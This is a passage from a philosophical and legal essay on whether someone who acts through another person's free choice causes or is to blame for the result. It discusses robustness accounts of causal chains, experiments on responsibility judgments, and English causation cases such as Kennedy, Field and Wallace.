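Deery and Nahmias could say that being a causal source is a matter of degree. Tierney and Glick admit that this gives a plausible verdict on the boss and the assassin, but they think it would undermine the purpose of Deery and Nahmias's account, which was to show that manipulated people are not the source of what they do.

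Their other example seems more damaging, because it also affects Usher's account. A distracted driver crashes at a pothole, and a truck with an alert, careful driver makes the crash worse. The truck is so heavy that its driver's behaviour might predict the crash over a wider range of conditions than the distraction does. Still, only the distracted driver is to blame. Tierney and Glick conclude that stability indicates where we could best have prevented an outcome, which need not be where the blame lies. Appealing to intention wouldn't help Usher distinguish the drivers, because neither intended to crash.

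### People as robust links

Usher's explanation of where robustness comes from suggests that a person in the middle can make the chain robust, whereas these arguments assume that a person makes it fragile. Usher borrows William James's comparison between iron filings, which stay pressed against a card placed between them and a magnet, and Romeo, who climbs the wall to get to Juliet. Agents keep to a goal by correcting for obstacles. Once Nora's assistant has decided to flood the cellar, a locked door or a jammed switch need not prevent the flood, but a wire cannot correct for a break.

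An assistant's success rate is therefore the chance of taking on Nora's goal multiplied by the chance of then achieving it. The fickle assistant might take on the goal 60 times in 100 and, having done so, almost never fail. If something also made the assistant very likely to take on the goal, the assistant could easily be more robust than a wire.

Blomberg, who argues that people can be to blame for what others freely do, points out that several things can make a free choice reliable. In Blomberg's main case, Stringer wants Mouzone dead and truthfully tells Omar that Mouzone murdered someone Omar loved. Omar freely decides to kill Mouzone and does. Blomberg sets the chance of success at 80%, the same as if Stringer had fired a gun himself. Omar might still have given up if he had seen a police car outside Mouzone's house. But his disposition to take revenge could also be so strong and settled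 that few changes of circumstance would have stopped him. Agreements and positions of authority normally make a person's choice more reliable too, and easier to foresee.

A determined first agent can also provide robustness. Suppose Stringer would have shot Mouzone himself if Omar had not. Stringer's intention then leads to Mouzone's death in many more circumstances, though Blomberg concedes that it does not necessarily lead to Omar killing him in more of them. Usher's measure might not count this, because it varies the circumstances while keeping the action fixed, and shooting Mouzone is a different action from talking to Omar. But Usher does count the extra shots of a murderer who keeps firing until the victim is dead, and those are further actions too. Either way, a plan that Stringer never carried out seems better evidence of how much he wanted the death than of how closely he was connected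 to Omar's act of killing.

Blomberg's more important reply is that responsibility doesn't require robustness at all. In one example, taken from a Reddit writing prompt, a serial killer uses Rube Goldberg machines, which are absurdly complicated contraptions. Nearly any disturbance would stop such a machine, but if it works as the killer planned, the killer has killed someone. No second agent is involved, so fragility alone doesn't prevent an attribution of action or responsibility.

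Blomberg's other example, from the philosopher Alfred Mele, does involve a second agent. Diana, a supremely intelligent being in a deterministic universe, wants a certain event to occur in thirty years. She works out exactly which zygote to create so that the resulting person, Ernie, will deliberate rationally and bring it about. Suppose the event is Mouzone's death. The slightest difference in the background could have spoiled the plan, but Blomberg thinks Diana is fully to blame for the killing because she knew exactly which circumstances would hold. With that knowledge, she didn't need the plan to be robust.

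Philosophers disagree about how fragile Diana's plan is. Usher thinks it works only in the actual world, and so regards Ernie as responsible. Deery and Nahmias describe a more powerful Diana who can ensure the result in many possible circumstances, and Tierney and Glick agree that she would have planned differently if rain had been on the way. Blomberg objects that Mele's original Diana has no such powers. In a later paper, *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, Deery and Nahmias argue that perfect prediction is impossible in any world with natural laws like ours, even a deterministic one. If that is right, no actual person is in Diana's position, and we can foresee the results of our acts only when the causal chains are fairly robust.

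That fits Blomberg's conclusion that robustness matters mainly because it makes foresight possible. Lewis was similarly inclined to say that someone better at predicting fragile chains can kill in ways that others cannot. But even foresight may be too much to require. If someone sets Lewis's bomb to a 1% chance of going off, hoping that it will kill, and it does, they could not have predicted the death but would still seem to be to blame for it.

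### What people judge

Grinfeld and colleagues tested whether robustness affects ordinary judgments. They ran four experiments about people who succeed or fail at something they intend to do, and controlled for the probability of success in the later ones.

In the first experiment, 102 people recruited online watched clips of a player throwing a dart. Depending on where the dart landed, a computer rolled one, two or three dice, and the player won if the total was at least six. The chance of winning is about 17% with one die, 72% with two and 95% with three. When the player won, each extra die raised people's ratings of how responsible the player was and how far the player caused the win. With the same number of dice, landing nearer the centre made no difference to the ratings, which counts against the idea that people were simply rewarding skill. But more dice also meant a higher chance of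 winning, so this experiment could not separate the effect of robustness from that of probability.

The second experiment used free kicks in soccer. Some players curled the ball around a wall of moving defenders, which works wherever the defenders stand, and others shot straight at the wall and depended on a gap opening. The scoring rates, one low and one high, were the same for both kinds of player. Among 22 participants who watched sample kicks, the curling players got more responsibility and praise for a goal. Among 20 who only read the scoring rates, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.095), but it was in a repeat with 46 people (p = 0.045). Skill may explain the difference, since a curling shot looks harder.

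The third experiment removed that difference by describing equally able candidates for a job at Google. The entrance exam would cover either algorithms or cryptography, and an unprepared candidate had a 30% chance of passing. Splitting three days of study between the topics raised the chance to 50% whichever came up. Spending all three days on one topic raised it to 70% if that topic came up and left it at 30% otherwise, which also averages 50%. Five days of study raised it to 60% for both topics if split, or to 90% for one topic if spent only on that one, leaving the other at 30%. The topic turned out to be cryptography. Twenty students in Tel Aviv rated how responsible successful candidates were for passing. The mean rating was 70 out of 100 for candidates who had studied both topics and 53 for those who had studied only cryptography, even though the second group had a better chance of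 passing once the topic was settled.

The fourth experiment repeated this with 60 students, half of whom rated responsibility and half how far the candidate's studying had caused the result. Candidates who passed after studying both topics, which made their success more robust, again got higher ratings for responsibility than those who had studied only cryptography. But they got lower ratings for causation, with a mean of 64 against 76. Grinfeld and colleagues suggest that people judge responsibility from the candidate's position before the exam, when nobody knew the topic, and judge causation from the circumstances that actually held.

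The pattern for failures was different. Candidates who had divided their time and failed got lower ratings for responsibility (47 against 67) and causation (37 against 67) than those who had studied only the wrong topic. Robustness, measured by counting circumstances, doesn't predict this, since a candidate who studied both topics has the same chance of failing whichever comes up. The researchers suggest that people consider how stable the path to the intended goal was, then reverse the judgment when the agent misses that goal.

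Blomberg objects that these experiments don't separate robustness from foresight. The third and fourth partly meet the objection, because the two candidates in each pair had the same average chance of passing. But a candidate who studied both topics knew that the chance was 50%, while one who studied only cryptography knew only that it would be either 70% or 30%. Grinfeld and colleagues themselves explain the results by what the candidates knew, so Blomberg's reading remains possible.

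None of the agents in these experiments acted through anybody else. The closest case was a second round of the third experiment, in which the computer picked algorithms but the head of recruitment overruled it and chose cryptography. Responsibility ratings fell slightly but significantly (p = 0.027), although the candidates had prepared in the same way and faced the same topic. This suggests that another person's choice may reduce judged responsibility independently of any change in robustness. But the evidence is weak, because only 20 participants took part, all of them rated this version second, and the head of recruitment was choosing an exam topic, not deciding whether to carry out a candidate's plan.

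### Who has the last word

Robustness explains well why successes can look lucky. People would probably give Nora more credit for a flood that came through the sound wire than for one through the frayed wire, and more for one through the loyal assistant than for one through the fickle assistant. But robustness does much less to explain why she started the pump herself with the frayed wire and didn't with the loyal assistant, who was more reliable.

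Suppose the loyal assistant and the sound wire work equally often and in an equally wide range of circumstances. They still fail for different kinds of reasons. Damp might stop the wire. The assistant might refuse to act on learning that a child is asleep in the cellar, but the wire would carry the current regardless. Such discoveries could be so rare that they barely affect the assistant's record, and counting the circumstances in which each works would treat the child and the damp alike. But only the assistant's refusal would be a decision about whether the flood should happen.

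After Nora presses the button, the flood still depends on the assistant's judgment about whether to cause it. The assistant differs from the wire because control has passed to another agent, which is how Bishop understood preemption when the other agent works inside a person's body. Nora's loss of control isn't enough to distinguish the two cases, because she can't control the result after pressing the button in either one. Blomberg similarly notes that a gunman who has pulled the trigger can no longer do anything if a bird flies into the bullet's path.

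An assistant doesn't lose the last word by becoming more reliable. One who has started the pump every time for twenty years still has it, if the record is perfect only because no good reason to refuse ever came up. An assistant who would start the pump no matter who was in the cellar still acts intentionally, but for Nora's purposes is much closer to a wire, because they are indifferent to what might count against the flood. A success rate doesn't measure that indifference.

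The assistant made the final decision, so it bears some responsibility, which a wire never could. It doesn't follow that Nora is less responsible, since she wanted the flood and chose a helper she expected to agree to it.

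## Does a free choice in between break the chain of causation?

Nora's assistant decides whether the cellar floods. Under an influential legal theory, the assistant therefore causes the flood, and Nora is at most an accomplice. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré set out the theory in *Causation in the Law* (1959). They held that a second person's free, deliberate and informed intervention normally ends the first person's criminal responsibility if the second person means to exploit what the first has done and the two are not acting in concert. This is the doctrine of *novus actus interveniens*, Latin for "a new intervening act".

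*Causation Outside the Law* (Lipton, 1992) quotes Hart and Honoré's example of a forest fire. A throws a lighted cigarette into some bracken, which catches fire. Just as the flames are about to die out, B deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. According to Hart and Honoré, B's act caused the forest fire and A's did not, even if A wanted the forest to burn.

They knew that the forest would not have burned without the cigarette. They asked how people pick out "the cause" from the many things without which an event would not have happened. For example, we attribute a house fire to the arsonist and not to the oxygen in the air. They answered that we look for a voluntary act or something abnormal. If we trace the forest fire back to B's petrol, we have found a voluntary act and normally look no further.

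Their reason for stopping there begins with the simplest cases of responsibility, in which we say that someone pushed, bent or broke a thing. Steward (2014), in *Causing Things and Doing Things*, quotes the passage in which they treat ordinary causal claims as longer-range versions of "he did it". If A's cigarette had needed only dry bracken and a normal breeze to start the fire, we could say "he caused the fire" in this sense. If the fire also needed B's petrol, it is no longer "a mere extension of the initiating action", and the comparison with "he did it" fails.

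This explains well why we would not say that A burned down the forest. But that concerns which actions we attribute to A, and in Bad Shot A seemed to have caused a death without killing anyone. Lipton makes a similar point about another of Hart and Honoré's examples. Someone negligently leaves a lift shaft open, and a boy who knows that the lift isn't there poses as the operator and invites a man to step in. On Hart and Honoré's account, the boy's trick prevents the negligence from being a cause of the man's injuries. Lipton thinks that we would certainly blame the boy, and perhaps not the negligent person, but might still call the open shaft a cause.

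Glanville Williams, an English criminal lawyer, defended the principle on different grounds in a 1989 article. Under his "autonomy doctrine", only the last person to exercise autonomy in the matter, together with any accomplices, is responsible for the result. That person must be old enough to be responsible, of sound mind, fully aware of what they are doing, and not under pressure that the first person created. As du Bois-Pedain (2021) notes in *Novus Actus and Beyond*, Williams conceded that this was not "a scientific theory about the universe". He accepted that human behaviour has causes that can be studied, and that judges can properly consider them when sentencing. He insisted only that courts should treat a person's will as the prime cause of their behaviour when deciding who is responsible for a result.

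Most people who get others to commit crimes for them count as accomplices. If A pays B to kill someone, criminal lawyers usually treat B as the killer and A as an accomplice. Williams thought the law needs special rules for accomplices because B's choice breaks the causal chain between A and the death. Du Bois-Pedain replies that A's payment may well be a cause of the death, and that the rules could instead serve to define and limit A's responsibility for it. On either view, A can go to prison for the murder even though B was free to refuse.

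### Heroin, customs officers and whisky

The doctrine has its greatest effect when the second person commits no crime, because the first person then can't be an accomplice. This was so in *R v Kennedy (No 2)*, which the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided in 2007. The case note *Manslaughter; Causation* (2008) reports that a man asked Kennedy for something to make him sleep. Kennedy told him to take care not to go to sleep permanently, prepared a syringe of heroin and gave it to him. The man injected himself, handed back the empty syringe and died.

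A jury convicted Kennedy of manslaughter, but the House of Lords quashed the conviction. The prosecution had to show that Kennedy had administered the heroin, and the judges held that the man had administered it to himself, knowing what it was. They also held that a supplier is never guilty of manslaughter when "a fully informed and responsible adult" freely takes the drug and dies.

Du Bois-Pedain finds it strange to present a man who craves his next dose as a model of free agency, since philosophers often use addiction as their standard example of unfreedom. The objection is fair if "free" refers to the man's control over his desires. But the judges meant only that he was a responsible adult whom Kennedy had neither pressured nor deceived. Freedom in this sense seems to be more a standard for deciding whose decision it was than a fact about how the decision came about.

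In *R v Latif* (1996), the first agent intended exactly the outcome that occurred, whereas Kennedy did not want anyone to die. Shahzad, a dealer, handed over heroin in Pakistan for delivery to Britain, but the man who took it was an informer, and a British customs officer then carried the drugs into the country. The House of Lords held that the officer's act broke the chain because he knew what was in the packages and was acting for purposes of his own, not in concert with Shahzad. Shahzad's conviction stood only because the offence also covered attempts. Bernstein wanted much the same result for Bad Shot, but both cases are complicated by the fact that the intermediary, besides being free, was pursuing a different project from the first agent's.

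*R v Field* raised the question of whether a choice is still informed if the first agent conceals a wish to kill. Peter Farquhar, a retired teacher, believed he was in a loving relationship with Benjamin Field and changed his will in Field's favour. Field secretly drugged him many times, encouraged him to drink and tried to convince him that he was developing dementia. Farquhar died in October 2015, probably from the combined effects of whisky and a prescribed sedative. The prosecution alleged that Field was present and, intending to kill Farquhar, gave him alcohol or the sedative, or smothered him. Field said he had left the bottle as a temptation and gone.

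The Court of Appeal's *Benjamin Luke Field v R* (2026) records the trial judge's direction to the jury that giving Farquhar the whisky could count as a cause of death unless Farquhar knew that Field meant it to kill him. The jury convicted Field of murder in 2019, and the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction in 2021. The court compared Farquhar to a weak swimmer who goes into the sea because a companion has falsely promised to help if anything goes wrong. The companion's secret intention makes the swim more dangerous than the swimmer realises.

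Du Bois-Pedain objected that people don't usually choose drinking companions as a safety measure, and that Farquhar knew he was drinking whisky. The first point may overlook that someone who drinks himself unconscious beside a partner might well expect the partner to call an ambulance. The second point prevailed in April, when the Court of Appeal (2026) quashed the conviction. The court held that Field's secret intention did not make Farquhar's decision to drink any less free, deliberate or informed, and it saw no material difference between Field's conduct with the whisky and Kennedy's with the heroin. In December the Supreme Court unanimously agreed that a supplier's hidden wish to kill does not make the drinker's choice uninformed, according to Scottish Legal News' *Supreme Court dismisses Crown appeal over causation in Benjamin Field murder case*. *Kennedy* remains good law, and Field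 faces a retrial.

The ruling concerns what Farquhar chose. If Field slipped the sedative into his food, Farquhar made no choice about the sedative. The Court of Appeal criticised the trial judge for not making the jury decide how Farquhar came to take it. As for the whisky, an intention to kill does not restore a causal link that the victim's free choice would otherwise break.

### Choices that leave the chain intact

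In *R v Pagett* (1983), an armed man used a teenage girl as a shield and fired at police officers, who fired back and killed her. The Court of Appeal upheld his conviction for manslaughter. It reasoned that officers who defend themselves reasonably and in the course of their duty do not act voluntarily in the sense that would break the chain of causation.

An officer who aims and fires in self-defence still does so deliberately. Du Bois-Pedain points out that the shooting was voluntary enough to support civil liability for negligently killing the hostage. If freedom is a fact about the officer, it is hard to see how the same shot could be free in a claim for compensation but unfree in a manslaughter case. The difficulty disappears if the two courts were settling different questions about who should answer for the death.

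Gardner, in an encyclopedia entry also called *Causation in the Law*, offers a better explanation of such results. He suggests that people bear more of the risk when they give others a reason to act than when they merely give them an opportunity. Pagett gave the officers an urgent reason to shoot, whereas Shahzad gave the customs officer an opportunity to carry heroin, and the officer's reasons for doing so came from his job. Gardner adds that this is surely not a causal distinction, since each man was equally necessary to what followed in his case.

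Courts have also been reluctant to find that a victim's reaction to an attack breaks the chain of causation. In *Roberts*, a woman jumped from a moving car to escape the driver's sexual advances. In *Blaue*, a stabbing victim refused a blood transfusion on religious grounds and died. Her refusal was at least as considered as the decision of Kennedy's customer to inject himself. Du Bois-Pedain suggests that the difference may be that Roberts and Blaue forced their victims to respond in some way, whereas Kennedy's customer could have declined.

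That explanation is harder to apply to *Wallace*, where the victim had more than a year to decide. In 2015 Berlinah Wallace poured acid over her former partner while he slept, to disfigure him so badly that nobody else would want him. He spent six months in an induced coma and woke to constant pain and worsening disability. After doctors ruled out any improvement, he asked for euthanasia in Belgium. Doctors there confirmed that he was of sound mind and that his request was voluntary and lasting, and gave him a lethal injection.

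The trial judge ruled that there was no murder case to answer, but the Court of Appeal disagreed in 2018. It treated the death as a suicide and directed the judge to ask the jury whether it had been reasonably foreseeable that the victim would kill himself because of his injuries. The jury acquitted Wallace of murder and convicted her only for the attack, for which she received a life sentence with a minimum term of 12 years. Du Bois-Pedain takes the acquittal to mean that the jury did not find that she had caused the death, though English juries do not give reasons for their verdicts.

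The patient's choice and the doctor's choice both came between the acid and the death, and both were about as deliberate and informed as choices can be. The criminal lawyers Simester and Sullivan emphasise that the doctor had no duty to give the injection and probably did so out of compassion. Du Bois-Pedain responds with the example of a rape victim who becomes pregnant and has an abortion. The doctor may be free to refuse to perform it, but nobody would doubt that the rapist is causally responsible for it. This seems right about the doctors, who were carrying out the patient's wishes, but it doesn't address the patient's own decision. The Court of Appeal asked whether that decision was foreseeable, not whether it was free.

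### Innocent agents

A choice doesn't break the chain if the person who makes it is what lawyers call an innocent agent. If A tells a nurse that a syringe of poison contains medicine, and the nurse kills a patient with it, A has committed murder, as if the nurse were an instrument. Gardner gives the examples of people hypnotised, drugged or deceived into doing harm, and notes that the law classes killing through them with killing by a spring-gun or a man-trap.

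*R v Michael*, an English case from 1840, involved two innocent agents. A mother who wanted her baby dead gave the baby's nurse a bottle of poison and said it was medicine. The nurse thought the baby didn't need it and left it on the mantelpiece. Her five-year-old son later gave some to the baby, who died. The judges upheld the mother's conviction for murder, although the nurse had decided against using the bottle and nobody had planned for the boy to find it.

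These cases count against the idea that agency alone breaks the chain. A nurse who gives an injection acts intentionally and skilfully, and would adjust if the patient moved. A five-year-old boy who feeds a baby from a bottle also acts on purpose. On the usual philosophical definition, both are second agents, so the chains that run through them are heteromesial. But the nurse does not know that she is killing anyone, and the boy is too immature to be held responsible for it.

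Hart and Honoré could reply that the nurse's knowledge makes a causal difference. If she knows that the syringe contains poison, the patient's death depends on her judgment about whether to kill, just as the flood depended on the loyal assistant's judgment about whether to cause it. If she believes that it contains medicine, only A makes a judgment about the killing. This difference explains why the information that matters is about the act. A nurse who knows that she is injecting poison is informed even if she doesn't know that A stands to inherit, and the *Field* rulings apply the same idea to Farquhar and the whisky.

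But the reply shows only that the death has another cause when the nurse knows the truth. A's instruction leads to the injection in both versions, and the patient would have lived without that instruction.

Coercion is harder for Hart and Honoré to explain in causal terms. Someone who kills because A is threatening their family knows what they are doing and makes a judgment about it. Yet Williams's doctrine leaves A responsible, because A created the pressure. Gardner notes that coercion may reduce or remove the killer's guilt, but that their causal contribution to the death seems to be the same as if nobody had threatened them.

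### Causing someone to choose

The philosopher Joel Feinberg attacked the principle more directly in "Causing Voluntary Actions", an early response to Hart and Honoré. He argued that people trigger one another's actions all the time, and that there is nothing mysterious about causing someone to act voluntarily. He proposed that the more expectable behaviour is, the less likely it is to break the chain, whether or not it is voluntary.

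Hart and Honoré had already conceded something like this. Lipton notes that their account makes an exception for opportunities that people are known to exploit. If I leave my car unlocked overnight in New York and someone steals it, my carelessness is still a cause of the loss. The thief chooses as freely as the person who pours petrol on the bracken, but the thief's choice is easier to predict.

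Feinberg also compared a person's readiness to act with how easily a trigger pulls. If the slightest stimulus sets B off, most of the explanation lies in B's own character, and we are more willing to call the act B's alone. If A had to supply an overwhelming stimulus, the act belongs partly to A. This test can conflict with the predictability test. Someone who sets fires at the least provocation is highly predictable, so A remains connected to the fire under the predictability test, but under the trigger test the fire belongs mostly to the arsonist because so little was needed to set him off. The tests also conflict in *Kennedy*. A man who has asked for heroin is very likely to use the syringe he is given, but his own desire for the drug explains why he wanted to, and nothing Kennedy did to him does.

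Du Bois-Pedain draws on Feinberg's ideas to build an alternative to the "free, deliberate and informed" test. A court should first establish how the harm came about, and then judge to what degree the later choice is attributable to the later person's character and to what degree it is attributable to what the first person did. If the later person was easily prompted to act, that does not excuse a first person who knowingly exploited this weakness. This resolves the conflict in the arsonist's case if A knew about the arsonist's habits.

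The framework gives a clear answer in *Wallace*. The victim had endured six months in a coma and further painful treatment, and asked to die only when there was no hope of improvement. It took an extreme stimulus to make him choose death, and Wallace had supplied it in an attempt to ruin his life. In *Field*, the framework gives a different result from the one the courts eventually reached. Du Bois-Pedain agreed in 2021 that Farquhar's decision to drink was informed, but thought that months of manipulation had made the drinking much less his own. Now that the Supreme Court has reaffirmed *Kennedy*, such manipulation presumably helps an English prosecutor only if it made the victim's choice less than free, deliberate and informed.

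The first agent's intention also matters in the framework, consistent with the legal maxim that intended consequences are never too remote. Du Bois-Pedain argues that foreseeability matters because harm I can't foresee gives me no reason to refrain from an act, and it would be unfair to hold me responsible for it. But if I act in order to cause the harm, I already have sufficient reason not to act, however unlikely I am to succeed.

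A familiar counterexample is a nephew who recommends a cruise to his rich uncle in the hope that the ship will sink, and it does. Du Bois-Pedain answers that nobody could realistically see the recommendation as part of a project of killing the uncle. That seems right if the nephew makes an idle remark, but less so if he researches unsafe ships and pays for the ticket. *Latif* is another difficulty, since smuggling the heroin was certainly Shahzad's project. Perhaps the customs officer's independent reasons outweigh Shahzad's intention, but such results are hard to predict under a test with so many factors and no fixed weights. Under Hart and Honoré's formula, Kennedy can at least know in advance how his case would be decided.

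Whatever its legal merits, the argument from intention is about fairness, not causation, because what caused the ship to sink does not depend on whether the nephew wanted it to.

### Do free choices have causes?

All of this assumes that one person can cause another's free choice. If that were impossible, Hart and Honoré's principle would be literally true, because nothing Kennedy did could have caused the injection. According to du Bois-Pedain, the principle comes from a view of this kind, on which either A's will or B's will controls what B does, so an act that is B's doing can't also be A's. Brand's principle that nobody can perform another person's action is similar, but causing someone's action is different from performing it.

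A more radical version holds that free acts have no causes outside the agent. The philosopher Carl Ginet provides some of the materials for it in *On Action* (1990). Steward describes his argument that a causal account does not fit mental actions such as deciding, so that causing something can't be essential to acting. Ginet also thinks that earlier events never determine a free act. Someone might then argue as follows:

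1. Nothing that happens before a free choice necessitates it.
2. Whatever causes an event necessitates it.
3. So nothing that happens before a free choice causes it.

Even if Ginet is right about mental actions, his point does not establish this conclusion. It concerns what an action consists in, and an action that doesn't consist in causing anything could still have causes. The first premise is also controversial, because many philosophers think a choice can be free even if earlier events determine it.

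The second premise is the easiest to reject. Connecting Lewis's randomly triggered bomb caused the explosion without necessitating it. Similarly, Kennedy can still have caused his customer to use the syringe even though the customer could have put it down. The customer could not have injected himself without the syringe and was very likely to do so once he had it. Hart and Honoré would have difficulty defending the premise because, as Steward notes, they allowed the generalisations behind causal claims to have many exceptions.

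Steward rejects Ginet's argument but thinks that such arguments raise a real worry about treating actions as events that cause other events. She prefers the view that agents themselves cause things, and that their actions are the causing of those things. That would give the man who injected himself a special role, because he, and not merely some event in his brain, caused the injection. But someone else could still have caused him to inject himself.

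If free choices had no outside causes, then advertising, persuasion and payment would never cause anyone to do anything freely. Williams evidently did not believe this, because he wanted judges to consider the causes of an offender's behaviour at sentencing.

### Causation or responsibility?

The way courts apply the doctrine suggests that its main purpose is to allocate responsibility, because identical causal facts can lead to different results in different branches of the law. Gardner discusses a case in which a government department took young offenders on an outing and they vandalised some yachts. A court hearing a claim for damages may well treat the department as directly responsible for the damage, because the offenders' behaviour was predictable. A criminal court would normally treat the department as an accomplice at most. In *Kennedy* itself, Lord Bingham, who gave the leading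 opinion, warned against treating causation as a single concept that never varies with context.

A chain of causation can also break when nobody makes a choice. If A stabs someone, and the victim drowns because a bridge collapses under the ambulance, A is unlikely to be legally responsible for the drowning. Yet the victim was in the ambulance only because of the stabbing. Gardner finds it easy to see why the collapse is part of the explanation of the death, but much harder to see why adding it should remove the stabbing from that explanation.

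He nevertheless warns against concluding that causation has nothing to do with it. Courts choose which causal differences matter for responsibility, but those differences can still be real, and lawyers or historians may recognise causal distinctions that physicists have no use for. He takes a hybrid view in which the doctrine regulates causal connections but sometimes limits them according to who should bear a risk.

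That seems about right, as long as we keep the two parts separate. The heroin reached the man's bloodstream through his own informed choice, which is a fact about causation and a good reason to say that he injected it and Kennedy did not. The claim that Kennedy did not cause the death is much harder to accept as a description of what happened. It makes better sense as a decision that adults should answer for the risks they knowingly take, whatever we think of Kennedy morally. Legislatures can decide otherwise, and a number of American states have made suppliers criminally liable for their customers' deaths.

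## Can someone be to blame for what another person freely chose to do?

Kennedy's customer injected himself, so under English law Kennedy is not criminally liable for the death. But moral blame can extend further than criminal liability. Blomberg uses two cases that differ in little besides the intermediary to argue that someone can be fully to blame for what another person freely and intentionally does.

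In Testimony, Stringer wants Mouzone dead and tells Omar that Mouzone murdered Omar's beloved. Omar had believed the death was an accidental fall from a balcony. The news makes him want revenge, but he could resist the desire, and he decides freely. In Lone Killer, Stringer tracks Mouzone down and does the shooting himself. Stringer knows in both cases that he has an 80% chance of success, so different odds can't explain a difference in blame.

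Blomberg uses "fully" to blame to mean that Stringer has no excuse and deserves blame in proportion to how bad a result he intended and foresaw. Stringer is not necessarily the only one to blame. Unlike a handgun, which nobody blames, Omar is also fully to blame in Testimony.

### From a movement to a death

The argument starts with basic actions, such as decisions and bodily movements, because people control these directly. Being responsible for an action, in the sense Blomberg has in mind, means being open to blame for it if it was bad and to praise if it was good. He lists five conditions that are jointly enough for this:

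- The agent acts freely.
- The agent knows what he or she is doing.
- The agent understands its moral significance, if it has any.
- The agent can feel and understand moral emotions such as guilt and indignation.
- The agent's motives are his or her own, and not the product of manipulation that bypassed the agent's reasoning.

For the agent to deserve blame, the action must also be wrong, and it must show ill will, indifference or a lack of concern. Stringer can meet all these conditions in both cases. In Lone Killer, his basic action is bending a finger, and in Testimony it is moving his lips, tongue and vocal cords.

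To get from these movements to Mouzone's death, Blomberg adapts a principle from the philosopher Carolina Sartorio. Suppose that someone is responsible for an action, and that the action causes an outcome. If the person intended and foresaw that the action would cause the outcome, or was likely to, in roughly the way it did, then the person is responsible for the outcome and for bringing it about. A parallel principle covers blame. The argument then runs as follows:

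1. In each case, Stringer is to blame for a basic action, partly because he intended and foresaw that it would lead to Mouzone's death.
2. In each case, the action caused the death in roughly the way he intended and foresaw.
3. Blame for an action passes to results that come about in that way.
4. So in each case, Stringer is to blame for the killing.

The third step places no condition on what the causal chain is made of. Stringer intended, foresaw and caused Omar's shooting of Mouzone, so blame passes to the shooting just as it passes to the bullet's hitting Mouzone. The shooting manifests both Omar's ill will and Stringer's.

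The words "in roughly the way" are meant to exclude deviant chains. In Bad Shot, A did not foresee waking a second assassin, so the principle does not make A responsible for the death. It doesn't rule out A's responsibility either, because it states only one way a person can become responsible for an outcome. Blame for a death from David Lewis's random bomb, set to a 1% chance of exploding, would also need some other basis.

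The second step assumes that Stringer can cause a free choice. Blomberg defends this with a case in which Stringer poisons Mouzone's food and Omar has the antidote. If Omar withholds it, Stringer's poison still causes Mouzone's death, even though Omar could have prevented it. The parallel isn't exact, because Omar only has to stand by in the poisoning case, while in Testimony he has to pull a trigger. But the poisoning case shows that an effect can be up to someone else and still be an effect of what Stringer did.

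The first step seems less secure for Testimony than for Lone Killer. Shooting someone out of malice is plainly wrong, but a good friend might tell a bereaved man how his beloved died. Blomberg allows that telling Omar the truth may not be culpable in itself, and says the fault lies in what Stringer intends and foresees. Someone who thinks that a bad motive never makes a permissible act wrong could reject this. But a well-meaning friend who saw an 80% chance of a killing would also have a strong reason to keep quiet, or at least to warn somebody, so what Stringer does is probably wrong whatever his motive.

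### Luck with bullets and luck with people

The argument depends most on the assumption that people can be to blame for things partly beyond their control. Philosophers call this resultant moral luck. If Stringer's gun jams, he has attempted murder rather than committed it, though he may have done exactly the same thing up to that point as if it had fired. Blomberg assumes that this difference matters without trying to prove it, but he points out that ordinary blame works this way. When we blame Stringer for killing Mouzone, we don't care which finger he used, and we might not even know whether he used a gun or a knife.

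Talbert (2024), in *Blameworthiness and Causal Outcomes*, rejects the assumption that how much blame someone deserves depends on what they caused. On his view, to deserve blame is to be a fitting target of resentment, which is a response to being denied the regard one is owed. Malice denies people that regard, and an injury that results from it is unwelcome but isn't a further failure of regard. In one of Sartorio's cases, a man sees a child drowning and decides not to help, unaware that sharks in the water would have stopped him. Sartorio thinks the sharks relieve him of some responsibility. Talbert thinks such causal puzzles are irrelevant to how much blame he deserves.

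Talbert doesn't object to saying that Stringer is to blame for a death if this means only that he caused it out of motives that deserve blame anyway. He objects to saying that the death makes Stringer deserve more blame. On his view, Stringer deserves as much blame if Omar stays at home as if Omar kills Mouzone.

If this is right, Blomberg can't claim that Stringer's blame extends to the killing in a way that makes him more blameworthy. But Stringer would still deserve as much blame for trying to have Mouzone killed as for trying to kill him, because his motives are equally bad in both cases. Blomberg therefore needs the assumption about luck to extend Stringer's blame to Omar's action, but not to show that Omar's involvement makes no difference to how much blame Stringer deserves.

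Anyone who wants to treat the cases differently has to accept that luck can affect Stringer's blame when a bullet carries out his intention, but deny this when Omar does. Lack of control doesn't justify this difference, because Stringer may be no more able to call back Omar than a bullet. Similarly, Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, thinks that a hitman changing his mind after getting the go-ahead is causally no different from the wind changing after someone has thrown a ball. If there is a relevant difference between Omar and the bullet, it is more likely that Omar has to answer for what he does.

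### Can guilt pass from one person to another?

In *Collective Responsibility*, H. D. Lewis (1948) considered it especially certain that nobody can be morally responsible for another person's conduct. (He is not the David Lewis who discussed the random bomb.) Writing soon after the Second World War, he was arguing against the idea that whole nations, or all of humanity, share the guilt of their worst members. In his view, a prime minister may "take the blame" for a colleague's decision because governments need such conventions, but this does not make the prime minister morally guilty. Otherwise, other people's choices could make us worse people, which Lewis found preposterous.

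Lewis applied this principle to a burglary. A hardened criminal leads it, a reluctant novice helps, an acquaintance with a grudge against the victim supplies information, and others cover the escape or sell the goods. In his view, "it is not one crime that we have but many", and each person is guilty only in proportion to his own part. But he added that the person who instigated it, whom the law might never reach, could be the worst offender morally.

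That concession gives Blomberg much of what he wants. Stringer's part in Mouzone's death is deliberately bringing about a murder, and someone guilty in proportion to that part could be as guilty as a murderer. The remaining dispute is whether Stringer's guilt extends to the killing itself. Here H. D. Lewis's reasoning seems to prove too much, since if Omar's decision to shoot can't make Stringer a worse person, neither can a bullet flying straight. Blomberg suspects that H. D. Lewis was really rejecting moral luck, and if so, the principle isn't specifically about other people's choices.

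Feinberg, who criticized Hart and Honoré, also denied that guilt can be vicarious. In *Коллективная ответственность* (2025), a Russian translation of a paper he gave in 1968, he distinguishes guilt from liability. A company that insures an employer against dishonest staff has to pay if an employee embezzles money and disappears, though the fault is entirely the employee's. Feinberg even imagines a system in which fathers volunteer in advance to serve their sons' prison sentences. A father would take on his son's punishment but not his guilt, because guilt consists in deliberately breaking a prohibition, which the father would not have done.

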